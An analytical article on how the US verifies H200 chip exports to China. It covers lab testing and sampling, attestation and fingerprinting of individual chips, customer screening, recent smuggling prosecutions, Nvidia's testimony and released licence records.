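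These tests establish a minimum, whereas BIS needs a maximum. If a chip reaches 1,500 TFLOPS, it can certainly do 1,500, but it might do 3,000 with different settings. To estimate the maximum, the lab can calculate the theoretical peak from the chip's design. An H200 has 132 working streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each one performs 4,096 multiply-accumulate operations per clock cycle at 8 bits, and Nvidia's published speed assumes about 1.83 billion cycles per second:

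132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion multiply-accumulates per second

Doubling this gives 1,979 TFLOPS, and multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. A measured speed of 1,500 TFLOPS would be reasonable for such a chip. If the lab measured only 500, something would be limiting the chip's speed, and the result would warrant investigation. But the chip would pass under the rule, because 500 is below the declared figure.

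A smuggler would still find it very difficult to pass off a Blackwell chip as an H200. The smuggler would have to slow the chip's arithmetic at every bit length, slow its memory and links, and, for a B300, hide about half its memory, all by the right amounts. That would require control of the chip's firmware. Even then, anyone who removed the cooling hardware would see that the package was not an H200's.

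Nvidia controls the firmware, so if it used firmware to cap a Blackwell chip's 4-bit speed, the lab could honestly certify the capped speed. The rule doesn't require the lab to find out whether the cap is permanent.

### Testing a sample

The lab doesn't have to test every chip. In the explanation that accompanies the rule, BIS allows "representative sampling" from a batch, and the lab chooses the samples. The regulation itself requires a lab to review "every shipment" and doesn't mention samples, but Covington also reads it as allowing a representative subset. BIS sets no minimum sample size.

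The value of a sample depends on how many chips the lab tests and how many are wrong. Let f be the share of wrong chips in the batch. A chip picked at random is good with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all good with probability (1 − f)^n. The lab therefore finds at least one wrong chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to a batch of 10,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about that many H200s by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

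| Share of wrong chips | Number in 10,000 | 30 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 100 | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 500 | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Testing a sample of 300 is likely to reveal a large problem, such as a factory mix-up or an exporter who has filled a tenth of the shipment with something else, but it is likely to miss ten wrong chips in a batch of 10,000. The lab would have to test 9,500 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single wrong one in that batch.

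The size of the batch hardly affects these percentages, but it does affect how many bad chips can go undetected. One per cent of 10,000 chips would fill a dozen servers, and 1 per cent of 600,000 would fill 750. BIS's requirement to review every shipment therefore matters. A lab that tests 300 chips from each of sixty shipments has a good chance of noticing if one shipment is bad, whereas a single sample of 300 from all 600,000 chips could easily miss it.

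The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- **The lab picks at random.** If the exporter sets out the chips for testing, the result applies only to those chips.
- **The test recognises every wrong chip.** If it recognises only half of them, the chance of success with 300 tests at 1 per cent falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If it can't recognise them at all, as with a fast chip that firmware has slowed down, a larger sample is no help.
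- **The picks are independent.** Nvidia often sells H200s on boards of eight, and the chips on one board are likely to be all right or all wrong. A lab that tests 300 chips on 38 boards has then made only 38 independent picks, and its chance of finding a 1 per cent problem is about 32 per cent.
- **The sample is small compared with the batch.** Otherwise the true chance is slightly better than the formula gives.
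- **Nobody changes the batch afterwards.** The lab's result applies to the chips that were there when it took the sample.

### After the chips leave the lab

The rule does little to ensure that last assumption holds. It doesn't require the certificate to list serial numbers or the lab to seal the crates. Someone could replace chips on the way to the aircraft or after it lands, and the certificate would look the same. Without serial numbers, an inspector who finds an H200 in Shanghai two years later can't use the certificate to tell whether it was in the tested shipment.

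Firmware limits can also change after the test, though this matters little for the H200, which Nvidia sells to China at full speed.

Chips outside the licensed trade never reach an export lab. Small numbers of H200s have entered mainland China through middlemen and indirect routes, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. A smuggler who can sell Blackwell chips at such prices has little reason to disguise them as H200s and send them through an American lab, where the importer would also owe a tariff.

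### The testing record so far

Neither BIS nor Nvidia seems to have published the name of a testing lab, its fees or any of its results. BIS must know which labs exporters have used, because the rule requires exporters to report them. Kessler told Congress in July that his department had supplied a list of H200 applications and their status, but the list is confidential, according to AsiaOne.

Lawyers have criticised how much work applying takes. ArentFox Schiff warns of "certification risk" and expects applications from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". An exporter has to vouch for matters outside its control, such as its customer's screening procedures and the effect of its orders on factory capacity around the world. The lab test is probably one of the less risky parts of the application for Nvidia, which knows how fast its own chips are. BIS expected the rule to bring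 in about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork, excluding testing, would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application.

It is unclear whether testing has delayed any shipments. In late February, six weeks after the rule took effect, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled*, a Reuters report, attributed the delay to "guardrails built into the process" without singling out the lab test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that no chips had gone to China, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons wrote in May to ask for exact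 numbers. By August, Tom's Hardware described the Chinese government's approval of each purchase as the main obstacle.

Hong Kong has the same licence requirements as mainland China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*, so H200s sent there under the January policy must also go through an American lab. Quaggin reported that Kessler's "very small quantity" in mid-July covered both Hong Kong and the mainland. AsiaOne put the number of chips in Hong Kong at about 600,000 by November 6. If both statements are right, nearly all of those chips arrived within 17 weeks, at roughly 36,000 a week.

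Labs could have handled that many chips. If they had sampled 300 of every 10,000, they would have tested about 1,100 a week. Even testing every chip for an hour, eight to a server, would have taken only about 27 servers running day and night, though staff would have had to install more than 600 boards a day. At $30,000 a chip, importers would have owed about $4.5 billion in tariffs.

The estimate of 600,000 may also be wrong, or some of the chips may have come to Hong Kong directly from elsewhere in Asia, which BIS would normally refuse to license. The US government should be able to find out by comparing the number of H200s that entered the country for testing with the number that left for Hong Kong, since customs officials have records of the tariff payments and BIS has the lab certificates.

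## Proving the identity of an individual chip

A laboratory certificate need not list serial numbers, so anyone who later wants to check whether a particular chip in a Chinese data centre came from a licensed shipment must first identify the chip, then find out what Nvidia sold under that identity and to whom. In the smuggling cases that *5G CATS* (2026) reviews, investigators reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, while the chips themselves "reported nothing". Each of Nvidia's recent chips, however, contains a secret key with which it can prove its identity over a network.

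### Labels and software readings

Manufacturers print serial numbers on their modules and servers, and an inspector can compare these with Nvidia's list of what it shipped under a licence. The check takes seconds and works while the equipment is switched off. It is probably the only practical way to identify chips in crates in a Hong Kong warehouse.

A label is easy to replace, but checking the number on it against a list makes fraud harder. An invented number won't be on the list, and a copied one may turn up twice. To pass, a fraudulent owner would need the numbers of real H200s that the inspector won't see.

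Software on a running server can display identifiers stored in the chip or on its card, including the product name, a unique number, and a device ID that identifies the type of card. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer of second-hand H100s reported that the cards were made for ordinary server slots but had the device ID of the SXM5 version, which sits on a special board with other GPUs. The cards also had unexpected warranty stickers. They looked fine otherwise, and nobody in the thread could say whether they were counterfeit or just refurbished.

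The server's owner controls the software that displays these identifiers, so they will expose mistakes and careless fraud but not a determined owner.

### How attestation works

Attestation avoids this problem with cryptography. The chip signs its answer with a key that the server's owner can't read, so the owner can block the answer but can't alter it without detection. Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, which protects customers' data from the company whose servers they rent. Customers want proof that the chip is genuine before they send it anything secret, and someone checking exports can use the same proof.

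Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100. With the addition of a chip registry, a check would go like this:

1. **The factory sets a key.** During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the silicon. Every chip has a different one. Nvidia states that the key never becomes visible to software, firmware or the host computer.
2. **Nvidia issues a certificate.** The secret key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. Nvidia signs a certificate confirming that this public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
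3. **The checker sends a challenge.** This is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. **The chip replies.** It returns a signed report that contains the random number, the versions of its driver and firmware, and 64 measurements of its state. The signature comes from a second key, which the chip derives from its fused secret and its current firmware, and which the first key vouches for.
5. **The checker verifies the reply.** The signature must lead through a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root certificate, of which the checker keeps a separate copy. The checker also asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
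6. **The checker looks up the chip.** The registry shows which product Nvidia sold under that identity, who should own it and where it should be.

The random number prevents the owner from recording a valid reply and replaying it after the chip is gone. The sample challenge in Intel (2026), a guide to Intel's attestation service, has 64 hexadecimal digits. That allows about 10^77 values, too many for anyone to collect the replies in advance.

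Attestation is quick, and Nvidia's software can attest all eight GPUs in a server in one run, as Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows for H100s. But the server needs an Intel or AMD processor that supports confidential computing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), and somebody has to switch that feature on. A Chinese buyer has no obvious reason to do so to help an American checker, and a chip that is powered off can't be attested. The licence would therefore have to require regular attestation.

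### Can a reply separate two variants?

A valid reply proves that the chip is a particular genuine Nvidia GPU. It is less clear whether the reply also reveals the chip's model, such as H200 or H100.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in an attestation result. The result contains the chip's hardware model, unique identity number, and firmware and driver versions, and it records whether each step of the verification succeeded. It doesn't include the chip's speed, memory size or number of working SMs.

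In published examples, the hardware model field contains only the name of a silicon design. Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs gives the model as "GB100", although Intel's software supports both the B100 and the B200. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, includes a sample whose model field decodes to "GH100", the design behind both the H100 and the H200. Even the reference file in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* has "GB100" in a field that Nvidia describes as the product name. A checker who relied on the model field could tell a Blackwell chip from a Hopper one but couldn't tell an H100 from an H200.

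Other parts of the reply probably differ between variants. The reference files for drivers are named after the silicon design, but those for firmware are named with number codes. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a firmware "SKU" (one saleable version of a product) beside the description of each GPU. Since the signed report identifies the firmware, a checker with Nvidia's list of codes could probably work out the variant. However, this would be evidence about the firmware, and it is unclear from outside Nvidia whether an H100 would refuse firmware that Nvidia had signed for an H200.

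The measurements offer more direct evidence about the hardware. Nvidia's introduction to the reference files lists static hardware configuration among the things the chip measures. According to an Nvidia advisory, technicians can repair a Hopper chip by setting fuses that permanently disable a faulty memory channel. The chip then works normally, but its measurements change. Disabling some of a chip's processing blocks might well change them too.

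Nvidia doesn't explain the measurements in its published reference files. The entries have names like "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", and each value is a hash, a code that changes completely if anything in the underlying data changes. An outsider can see that two chips differ, but not that one has less memory. The sample in Kostal and colleagues lists "GB100 Fuses" among the items for which the verifier found no reference value. The sample is only an illustration and mixes Hopper and Blackwell names, but it suggests that verifiers may not always check the fuses.

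For future chips, Nvidia could remove any doubt about which product a chip is by writing the product name into each certificate at the factory. For chips it has already sold, it could publish or share a list that links every identity number to a product. A verifier could then use the signature to prove which chip had responded and look up its product in the list.

### Attacks on the key

Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret. Nvidia designed it to withstand an owner who controls the server's software and can intercept traffic between the server's parts. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design it to resist someone opening the package to probe the chip's internals, an attack they consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A state laboratory could accept losing many chips, though, and an extracted key would let an ordinary computer answer as if it were the missing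 GPU.

Because every chip has its own key, each successful attack would yield only one false identity, so the method is unattractive for hiding 10,000 chips unless somebody found an easy way to repeat it. It would be much worse if someone stole one of the keys Nvidia uses to sign certificates, because the thief could then create any number of fake GPU identities that look genuine.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what regulators could require of chips, concludes that using such features for governance still requires research and development. It describes them as better suited to tasks on a single GPU than to confirming what a whole cluster is doing. Identifying a chip is a single-GPU task, so the limitation on clusters matters less here than the need for further research and development.

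### What a registry would record

A chip registry would have to contain at least the following for each chip:

- the unique identity number from its certificate, and the serial numbers of the chip's module and server
- the exact product, including the number of working SMs and the amount of memory
- the licence, the shipment and the laboratory certificate
- the current owner and permitted location
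- a history of sales, repairs and failed checks

Nvidia presumably has most of the first two items in its manufacturing records, and BIS has the licences. The January 2026 rule doesn't link those records to the licences, but BIS could do so cheaply by requiring exporters to submit the identity numbers of the chips in every shipment.

Nvidia is the obvious company to run the registry because it already operates the attestation service. According to its privacy notice for that service, Nvidia collects the unique identities and IP addresses of GPUs and deletes the data once it no longer needs them. But Nvidia would be monitoring its own customers, and every chip it reported could cost it a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers three parties that could carry out checks: BIS, exporters, and independent auditors accredited by BIS. Avellar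 and Grunewald expect the private sector to do much of the work because BIS has a small budget and old technology, but they acknowledge that no accreditation system for auditors exists yet. It would be sensible for Nvidia to confirm each chip's identity and for BIS, or an auditor working for it, to record who may have the chip.

A chip contains no record of its owner, so the registry will be out of date after a resale unless someone reports it. The seller has no incentive to report an illegal sale. A second-hand buyer might have one, if they could check the registry before buying and knew that Nvidia would refuse to support a chip registered to someone else. If nobody reports the sale, the only sign of it is that the chip responds from an unexpected location or doesn't respond at all.

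Repairs can make a genuine chip fail attestation. When Nvidia began disabling faulty memory channels, five versions of its driver didn't recognise the new measurements, so chips repaired this way could fail until their owners updated the software. Attestation can also miss changes made during a repair. According to a reply in the forum thread about the second-hand H100s, a chip moved from an SXM5 module to a different card would still pass, because the key moves with the silicon. If Nvidia replaces a broken chip, the registry needs to add the new identity and cancel the old one, and somebody should check that the broken chip is returned.

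**Scrapping.** The certificates for the GPUs in Intel's sample expire on the last day of the year 9999, so a chip's identity stays valid after the chip is scrapped unless Nvidia revokes it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns that someone could extract identifiers from discarded chips and use them to disguise other chips. An owner could also report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. Revocation would prevent these identities from passing later checks, but it wouldn't stop the chips from working. To confirm that the chips had been destroyed, a regulator would have to see the remains.

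### Physical fingerprints

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its small manufacturing variations instead of by a secret key stored in the chip. They worry that a well-equipped owner could extract the key, leave a decoy that uses it to answer the checker, and move the real chip.

The program makes the chip's SMs race to update a shared counter. One thread, or sequence of instructions, in each SM tries to add one to the counter, and the program records the value each thread read, which shows the order in which they arrived. The threads repeat the race many times. Tiny hardware differences let some SMs reach the counter slightly sooner than others, so the pattern of results varies between chips of the same model.

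Someone could easily record a fixed pattern and replay it, so the program takes a random number, the seed, which determines which threads race and how long each waits before starting. A different seed gives a different pattern. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. A checker could later send the chip one of those seeds that no earlier check had used, and compare the chip's answer with the stored one.

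Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. They matched each later run to the most similar stored result from any of the 24 chips, and 98.8 per cent of the matches were correct. When they used the better match from two later runs, it was correct every time.

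This is good evidence that H200s differ measurably and that software alone can detect the difference. It is a long way from showing that the method would work on the chips that Nvidia sells to China:

- With so few chips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 98.5 to 100 per cent. An error rate of one in a hundred would be consistent with the result.
- Twenty-four chips form 276 pairs that the program could confuse. A thousand chips form 499,500.
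- Every later run came from one of the 24 registered chips, and the scoring always picked the nearest match. A stranger would have matched one of them too. A real check needs a threshold for rejecting chips that aren't close enough, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well one would work.
- Some runs on the same chip differed a good deal from each other. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.
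- Nobody has shown that an owner couldn't predict a chip's answers with a good enough simulation.

Fingerprinting also moves the secret from the chip to the registry. A checker can verify a signature with public information, but anyone who stole the stored fingerprints could impersonate any chip in the database. Recording enough fingerprints for weekly checks over five years would require 260 seeds, and running each one eight times would occupy a chip for about 100 minutes before sale. Nvidia has already shipped hundreds of thousands of H200s, presumably without recording their fingerprints. A checker could fingerprint them now and recognise them later, but their earlier history would remain unknown.

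Some researchers use the word "fingerprint" for signs of a chip's type. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), for example, derives a "GPU-class signature" from how a chip rounds numbers. This signature could reveal a different kind of GPU, but it would be the same for two chips of the same model and might be the same for an H100 and an H200.

### A data centre with 1,000 declared H200s

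Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 H200s, but 50 of them are another model, such as the H100 or Blackwell B200. The table shows what a checker would find if all 1,000 chips responded.

| Means of identification | If the 50 are H100s | If the 50 are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and serial numbers | All 50 if the labels are honest; perhaps none if someone has replaced them | The same, though an expert might notice the different hardware |
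| Software readings | 80 GB of memory instead of about 141, unless someone has altered the software | The wrong name and memory size, unless someone has altered the software |
| Attestation without a registry | Perhaps none, because the model field is "GH100" for both | All 50, because the model field is "GB100" |
| Attestation with a registry | All 50, with their true model | All 50, with their true model |
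| Fingerprints with a registry | Probably 50 mismatches, plus some false alarms | Probably 50 mismatches, plus some false alarms |

A thousand GPUs fill 125 servers, so the checker could attest all of them with 125 requests instead of relying on a sample. Fingerprints would also produce false alarms. If the error rate in Tee and Happel's test held for single runs, about 11 of the 950 genuine H200s would fail the first time. Running the program again should clear most of them. The checker could conclude that the chips that still failed were not the registered ones, but couldn't tell what they were.

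The owner might prevent the 50 wrong chips from answering. The checker would then have 950 valid replies, and the owner would have to explain the 50 missing ones. The owner couldn't replace them by repeating the replies of genuine chips, because the same identity numbers would appear twice.

The owner could forward the challenges meant for the 50 wrong chips to 50 registered H200s in another building and return their signed answers. The checker would then receive valid signatures from 1,000 different registered H200s, even though the 50 wrong chips were still in the racks. A remote checker would have to time the replies to detect this, but an inspector on site could cut the building's outside connections and challenge all 1,000 chips again.

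## Checking buyers, shipments and records

Officials can identify a chip from the chip itself, but to find out who bought it they depend on invoices, shipping papers and customer files. The people who wrote those records sometimes had a reason to lie.

### From Nvidia to the user

Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the company that will use its chips, and each sale along the way is another opportunity for smuggling. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained that server makers, distributors and resellers may each handle a chip before its user receives it.

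The table follows a server with eight AI chips that a company in Southeast Asia has ordered through a local reseller.

| Step | Record | Who can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker | Invoice and serial numbers | Nvidia | Where the finished server will go |
| The server maker builds and sells the server | Server serial number, list of parts, order naming a customer | The server maker's compliance staff | A named customer that is only a front |
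| The server crosses a border | Customs declaration, and a licence number if the rules require one | Customs officers, and BIS if the server leaves from the United States | A false description of the goods or the recipient |
| The distributor sells to the reseller | Purchase order, statement about the final user | The distributor, sometimes the server maker | Any sale after the next one |
| The reseller delivers to the user | Delivery and payment records | The reseller | A later resale that nobody reports |
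| The user runs the server | Warranty and support records | The server maker and Nvidia | A user who never asks for support |

Each company usually knows its own supplier and customer but doesn't verify the rest of the chain. Nvidia could have a perfect record of the chips it sold to the server maker and still not know who is running them two years later. BIS can demand records from any company that handles controlled goods, but it has to know which company to ask, and a reseller in another country may ignore the request or have closed down.

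An exporter that ships from the United States has to file an electronic declaration describing the goods, their value and the recipient. But although American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, factories in other countries make them. A server that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia may need a US licence, but it won't pass through US customs. Feldgoise points out that this overseas production makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice a diversion or intervene.

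Records are most useful when a checker can compare them with something hard to fake, such as a data centre's power supply. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a customer that orders 1,000 servers needs about 10 megawatts, before cooling. If the customer's data centre has a 2-megawatt connection, it can run at most 200 of them. The customer may have an innocent explanation, such as a second site under construction, but the seller has good reason to ask for it before shipping.

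### Screening customers

For licensed sales to China, the January 2026 rule requires the exporter to certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures", according to BIS's official summary. The law firm Finnegan describes the duties as strict "know your customer" procedures, a term from banking. In practice, the exporter checks the names of its customer and the customer's owners and directors against the US government's lists of restricted parties, and looks for warning signs such as an address that doesn't fit the business.

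Screening usually catches a listed company that uses its own name, but it often misses a newly created company, which has no history to find. Ownership is harder to check than a name, especially when the records are in another language and the real owner holds the shares through relatives or other companies.

The BIS rule also covers people who use the chips over the internet. Applicants have to identify remote users if they or their ultimate parent companies are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, this could mean listing nearly all its customers.

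BIS can investigate the names on such a list, and prosecutors can later use a false list as evidence. But cloud customers change, and the list covers only those at the time of the application. One company can also use an account that belongs to another. BIS and the other agencies decide on each application using the information they receive during the process, much of it from the exporter and the buyer, who both want the sale to go through.

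Sellers can also audit their customers after delivery by asking for records or visiting a site. A seller knows its own products and can compare the serial numbers in the racks with those on its invoices. But it has a commercial interest in not finding anything. If a customer refuses to open a room, the seller can stop selling to that customer but can't force a search.

### Customs data, tips and trackers

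According to Feldgoise, BIS also gets information from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies that have broken the rules, and end-use checks, in which US officials visit the buyer.

Licensing data can reveal that a licensed buyer has ordered far more than it needs, but it doesn't cover smugglers who never apply for a licence. Trade data covers more of the world in less detail. An analyst might see that a small country's imports of computers had tripled and its exports to China had risen soon afterwards, which would be a reason to look for particular companies. But customs codes group AI servers with other computers, so the data wouldn't show how many of the computers contained controlled chips. Smugglers could also keep servers out of the category by mislabelling them.

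A tip can be much more specific, because a warehouse worker or a rival reseller may know which crates went where. But BIS can't plan on getting one, because someone has to see the crime, recognise it and be willing to report it.

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in certain shipments of advanced chips that they considered likely to be diverted. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relays the report and the companies' responses. Dell said it was unaware of any trackers, AMD and the server maker Super Micro declined to comment, and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. Reuters couldn't establish how often agents had done this or which agencies took part. Agents need a warrant or the company's consent to place a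 tracker, and with a warrant they don't have to tell the company.

A tracker provides good evidence of a shipment's route because it doesn't depend on paperwork. If the declaration names a data centre in Malaysia and the box turns up in Shenzhen, either the declaration was false or somebody diverted the shipment. But a tracker follows only the packaging or server it is attached to, so it can't show where the chips go once somebody takes them out. Agents also choose shipments they already suspect, so the share of tracked shipments that reach China can't be used to estimate the overall rate of smuggling.

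### Three cases

The best information about how these checks fail comes from investigations, and the evidence in them is of very different strength.

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced a newly unsealed case in Texas over H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, which would be about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. A company called Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to exporting the chips, or trying to, between October 2024 and May 2025. Charges against two other men were still allegations at the time of the announcement. Prosecutors said the paperwork gave false information about the goods and their destination, so checks that relied on what the shipper had written failed. Investigators also had evidence from payments, more than $50 million of which they traced back to China. On the day the department announced the case, President Trump announced that Nvidia could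 sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

The second case is far larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling AI servers into China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The indictment values the servers at about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the records listed a company in Southeast Asia as the customer and that the servers then went on to China. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

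If the allegations are true, two checks failed in the Super Micro case. The named customer was real enough to pass screening, but it wasn't the user of the servers. The server maker's audits failed because, according to the indictment, the people involved had prepared non-working copies for auditors. Switching on the machines and verifying each chip's identity would have been more likely to expose the copies than counting boxes. The case also shows the limits of a company's internal controls when a senior insider is among those accused of evading them.

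The third and least settled case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Lawmakers suspect that Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed ended up in China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

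Here the seller's audit did produce a warning, but only after Nvidia had delivered the chips. The audit didn't establish what was in the boxes, and a refusal to show them isn't proof of smuggling. Most of what the public knows about Megaspeed came from journalists and then from Congress. In late November 2026, a Blackwell rack turned up in China at a site linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. This strengthens the suspicion but doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied the rack. To find out, somebody would need to match the rack's serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records.

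### Nvidia's changing account

For more than a year, Nvidia maintained that smuggling on any scale was implausible. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told reporters in May 2025. He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, too much to carry in a backpack. In other remarks that year, quoted by Reuters, he argued that Nvidia's customers knew diversion was not allowed, wanted to keep buying, and so "monitor themselves very carefully".

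The system's weight is little obstacle to a freight company, and both criminal cases concern commercial cargo with false papers. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a large cloud company could lose its supply of chips if Nvidia caught it cheating. But that argument doesn't apply to a small reseller that expects to make one very profitable sale and disappear.

A few days after the Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether these remarks had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences.

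On December 1, 2026, House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. He conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). But *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he largely answered that he didn't know or didn't recall. Two days later, he gave a clearer answer to Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Bourg (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties*, notes that Huang was under oath and continued to deny that Nvidia had knowingly violated export controls.

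Nvidia says that it complied with the rules and that others deceived it. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he promised to cooperate with any government inquiry. When Warren accused him of lying in his earlier statements, he answered that they had reflected what he believed.

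Even if all this is true, Nvidia could still have a legal problem. Under US export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Much therefore depends on what Nvidia heard about Megaspeed and when. Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would help to settle this. Nvidia's defence would be considerably weaker if the department had warned it before June 2025.

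Huang's previously undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang is also relevant to how much weight Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed deserve. He testified that he never gave her sensitive information. Even so, a government that relies on sellers to investigate their customers needs some assurance that the sellers' managers have no reason apart from the evidence to trust those customers.

Nvidia has since created the roles of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. It has also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help find smuggled chips. Huang now concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. This is a large change from the earlier claim that customers monitor themselves, and is probably more accurate.

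### Who received the licences

Smugglers bypass the licensing system, but it also has its own problems. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them.

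News reports have also said that 579,868 H200s were approved. The primary source for the approvals is the committee's press release, which draws on a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on the documents, gives the exact total as 879,868 chips in 21 applications, counting both the H200 and AMD's MI325X. If 579,868 of those chips were H200s, exactly 300,000 were MI325Xs, which is plausible because companies tend to apply for round numbers. But the press release doesn't divide the total between the two products, so it is safer to quote 879,868 for both together.

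An approved licence does not mean that the chips were delivered. According to J News Network, the records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". This agrees with a May 2026 Reuters report, cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), that no H200s had arrived. In the AsiaOne article, Chris McGuire, a former US official, criticises the share of chips "sent to China" that went to companies on a Pentagon list, but the records concern permission to send them.

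The approvals may explain why the estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong differs so much from Nvidia's reported sales. The estimate is close to the number of chips approved, 579,868. Perhaps Nvidia had shipped nearly everything that BIS had approved by May. Or perhaps someone confused the number approved with the number delivered, in which case far fewer than 600,000 are in Hong Kong. Shipping records could show which explanation is right, but nobody has published them.

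According to the records, BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these make up 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS may approve sales to companies on that list, but McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department conducted a serious national security review before doing so. The department replied that applicants had to meet significant extra requirements under the January rule. BIS didn't approve every chip requested. Nvidia applied in December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, about three times the number of chips of both kinds that BIS approved for Tencent.

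Not all the intermediary firms are as easy to find as large internet companies. The committee objected that Nvidia had proposed to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in its sales. J News Network names three firms, Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, that appear on several Nvidia applications. The committee cites public reports of diversion risk for all three. Neither the committee's description nor the press reports behind it prove that any of them smuggled anything.

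New York Times reporters had already visited some of the addresses and found that two Chinese companies with approval for H200s had empty offices, and that receptionists in the buildings had never heard of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Executives at the companies also had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. One of the companies, New Matrix, had permission to assemble H200 servers and has ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted Chinese investment firm, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

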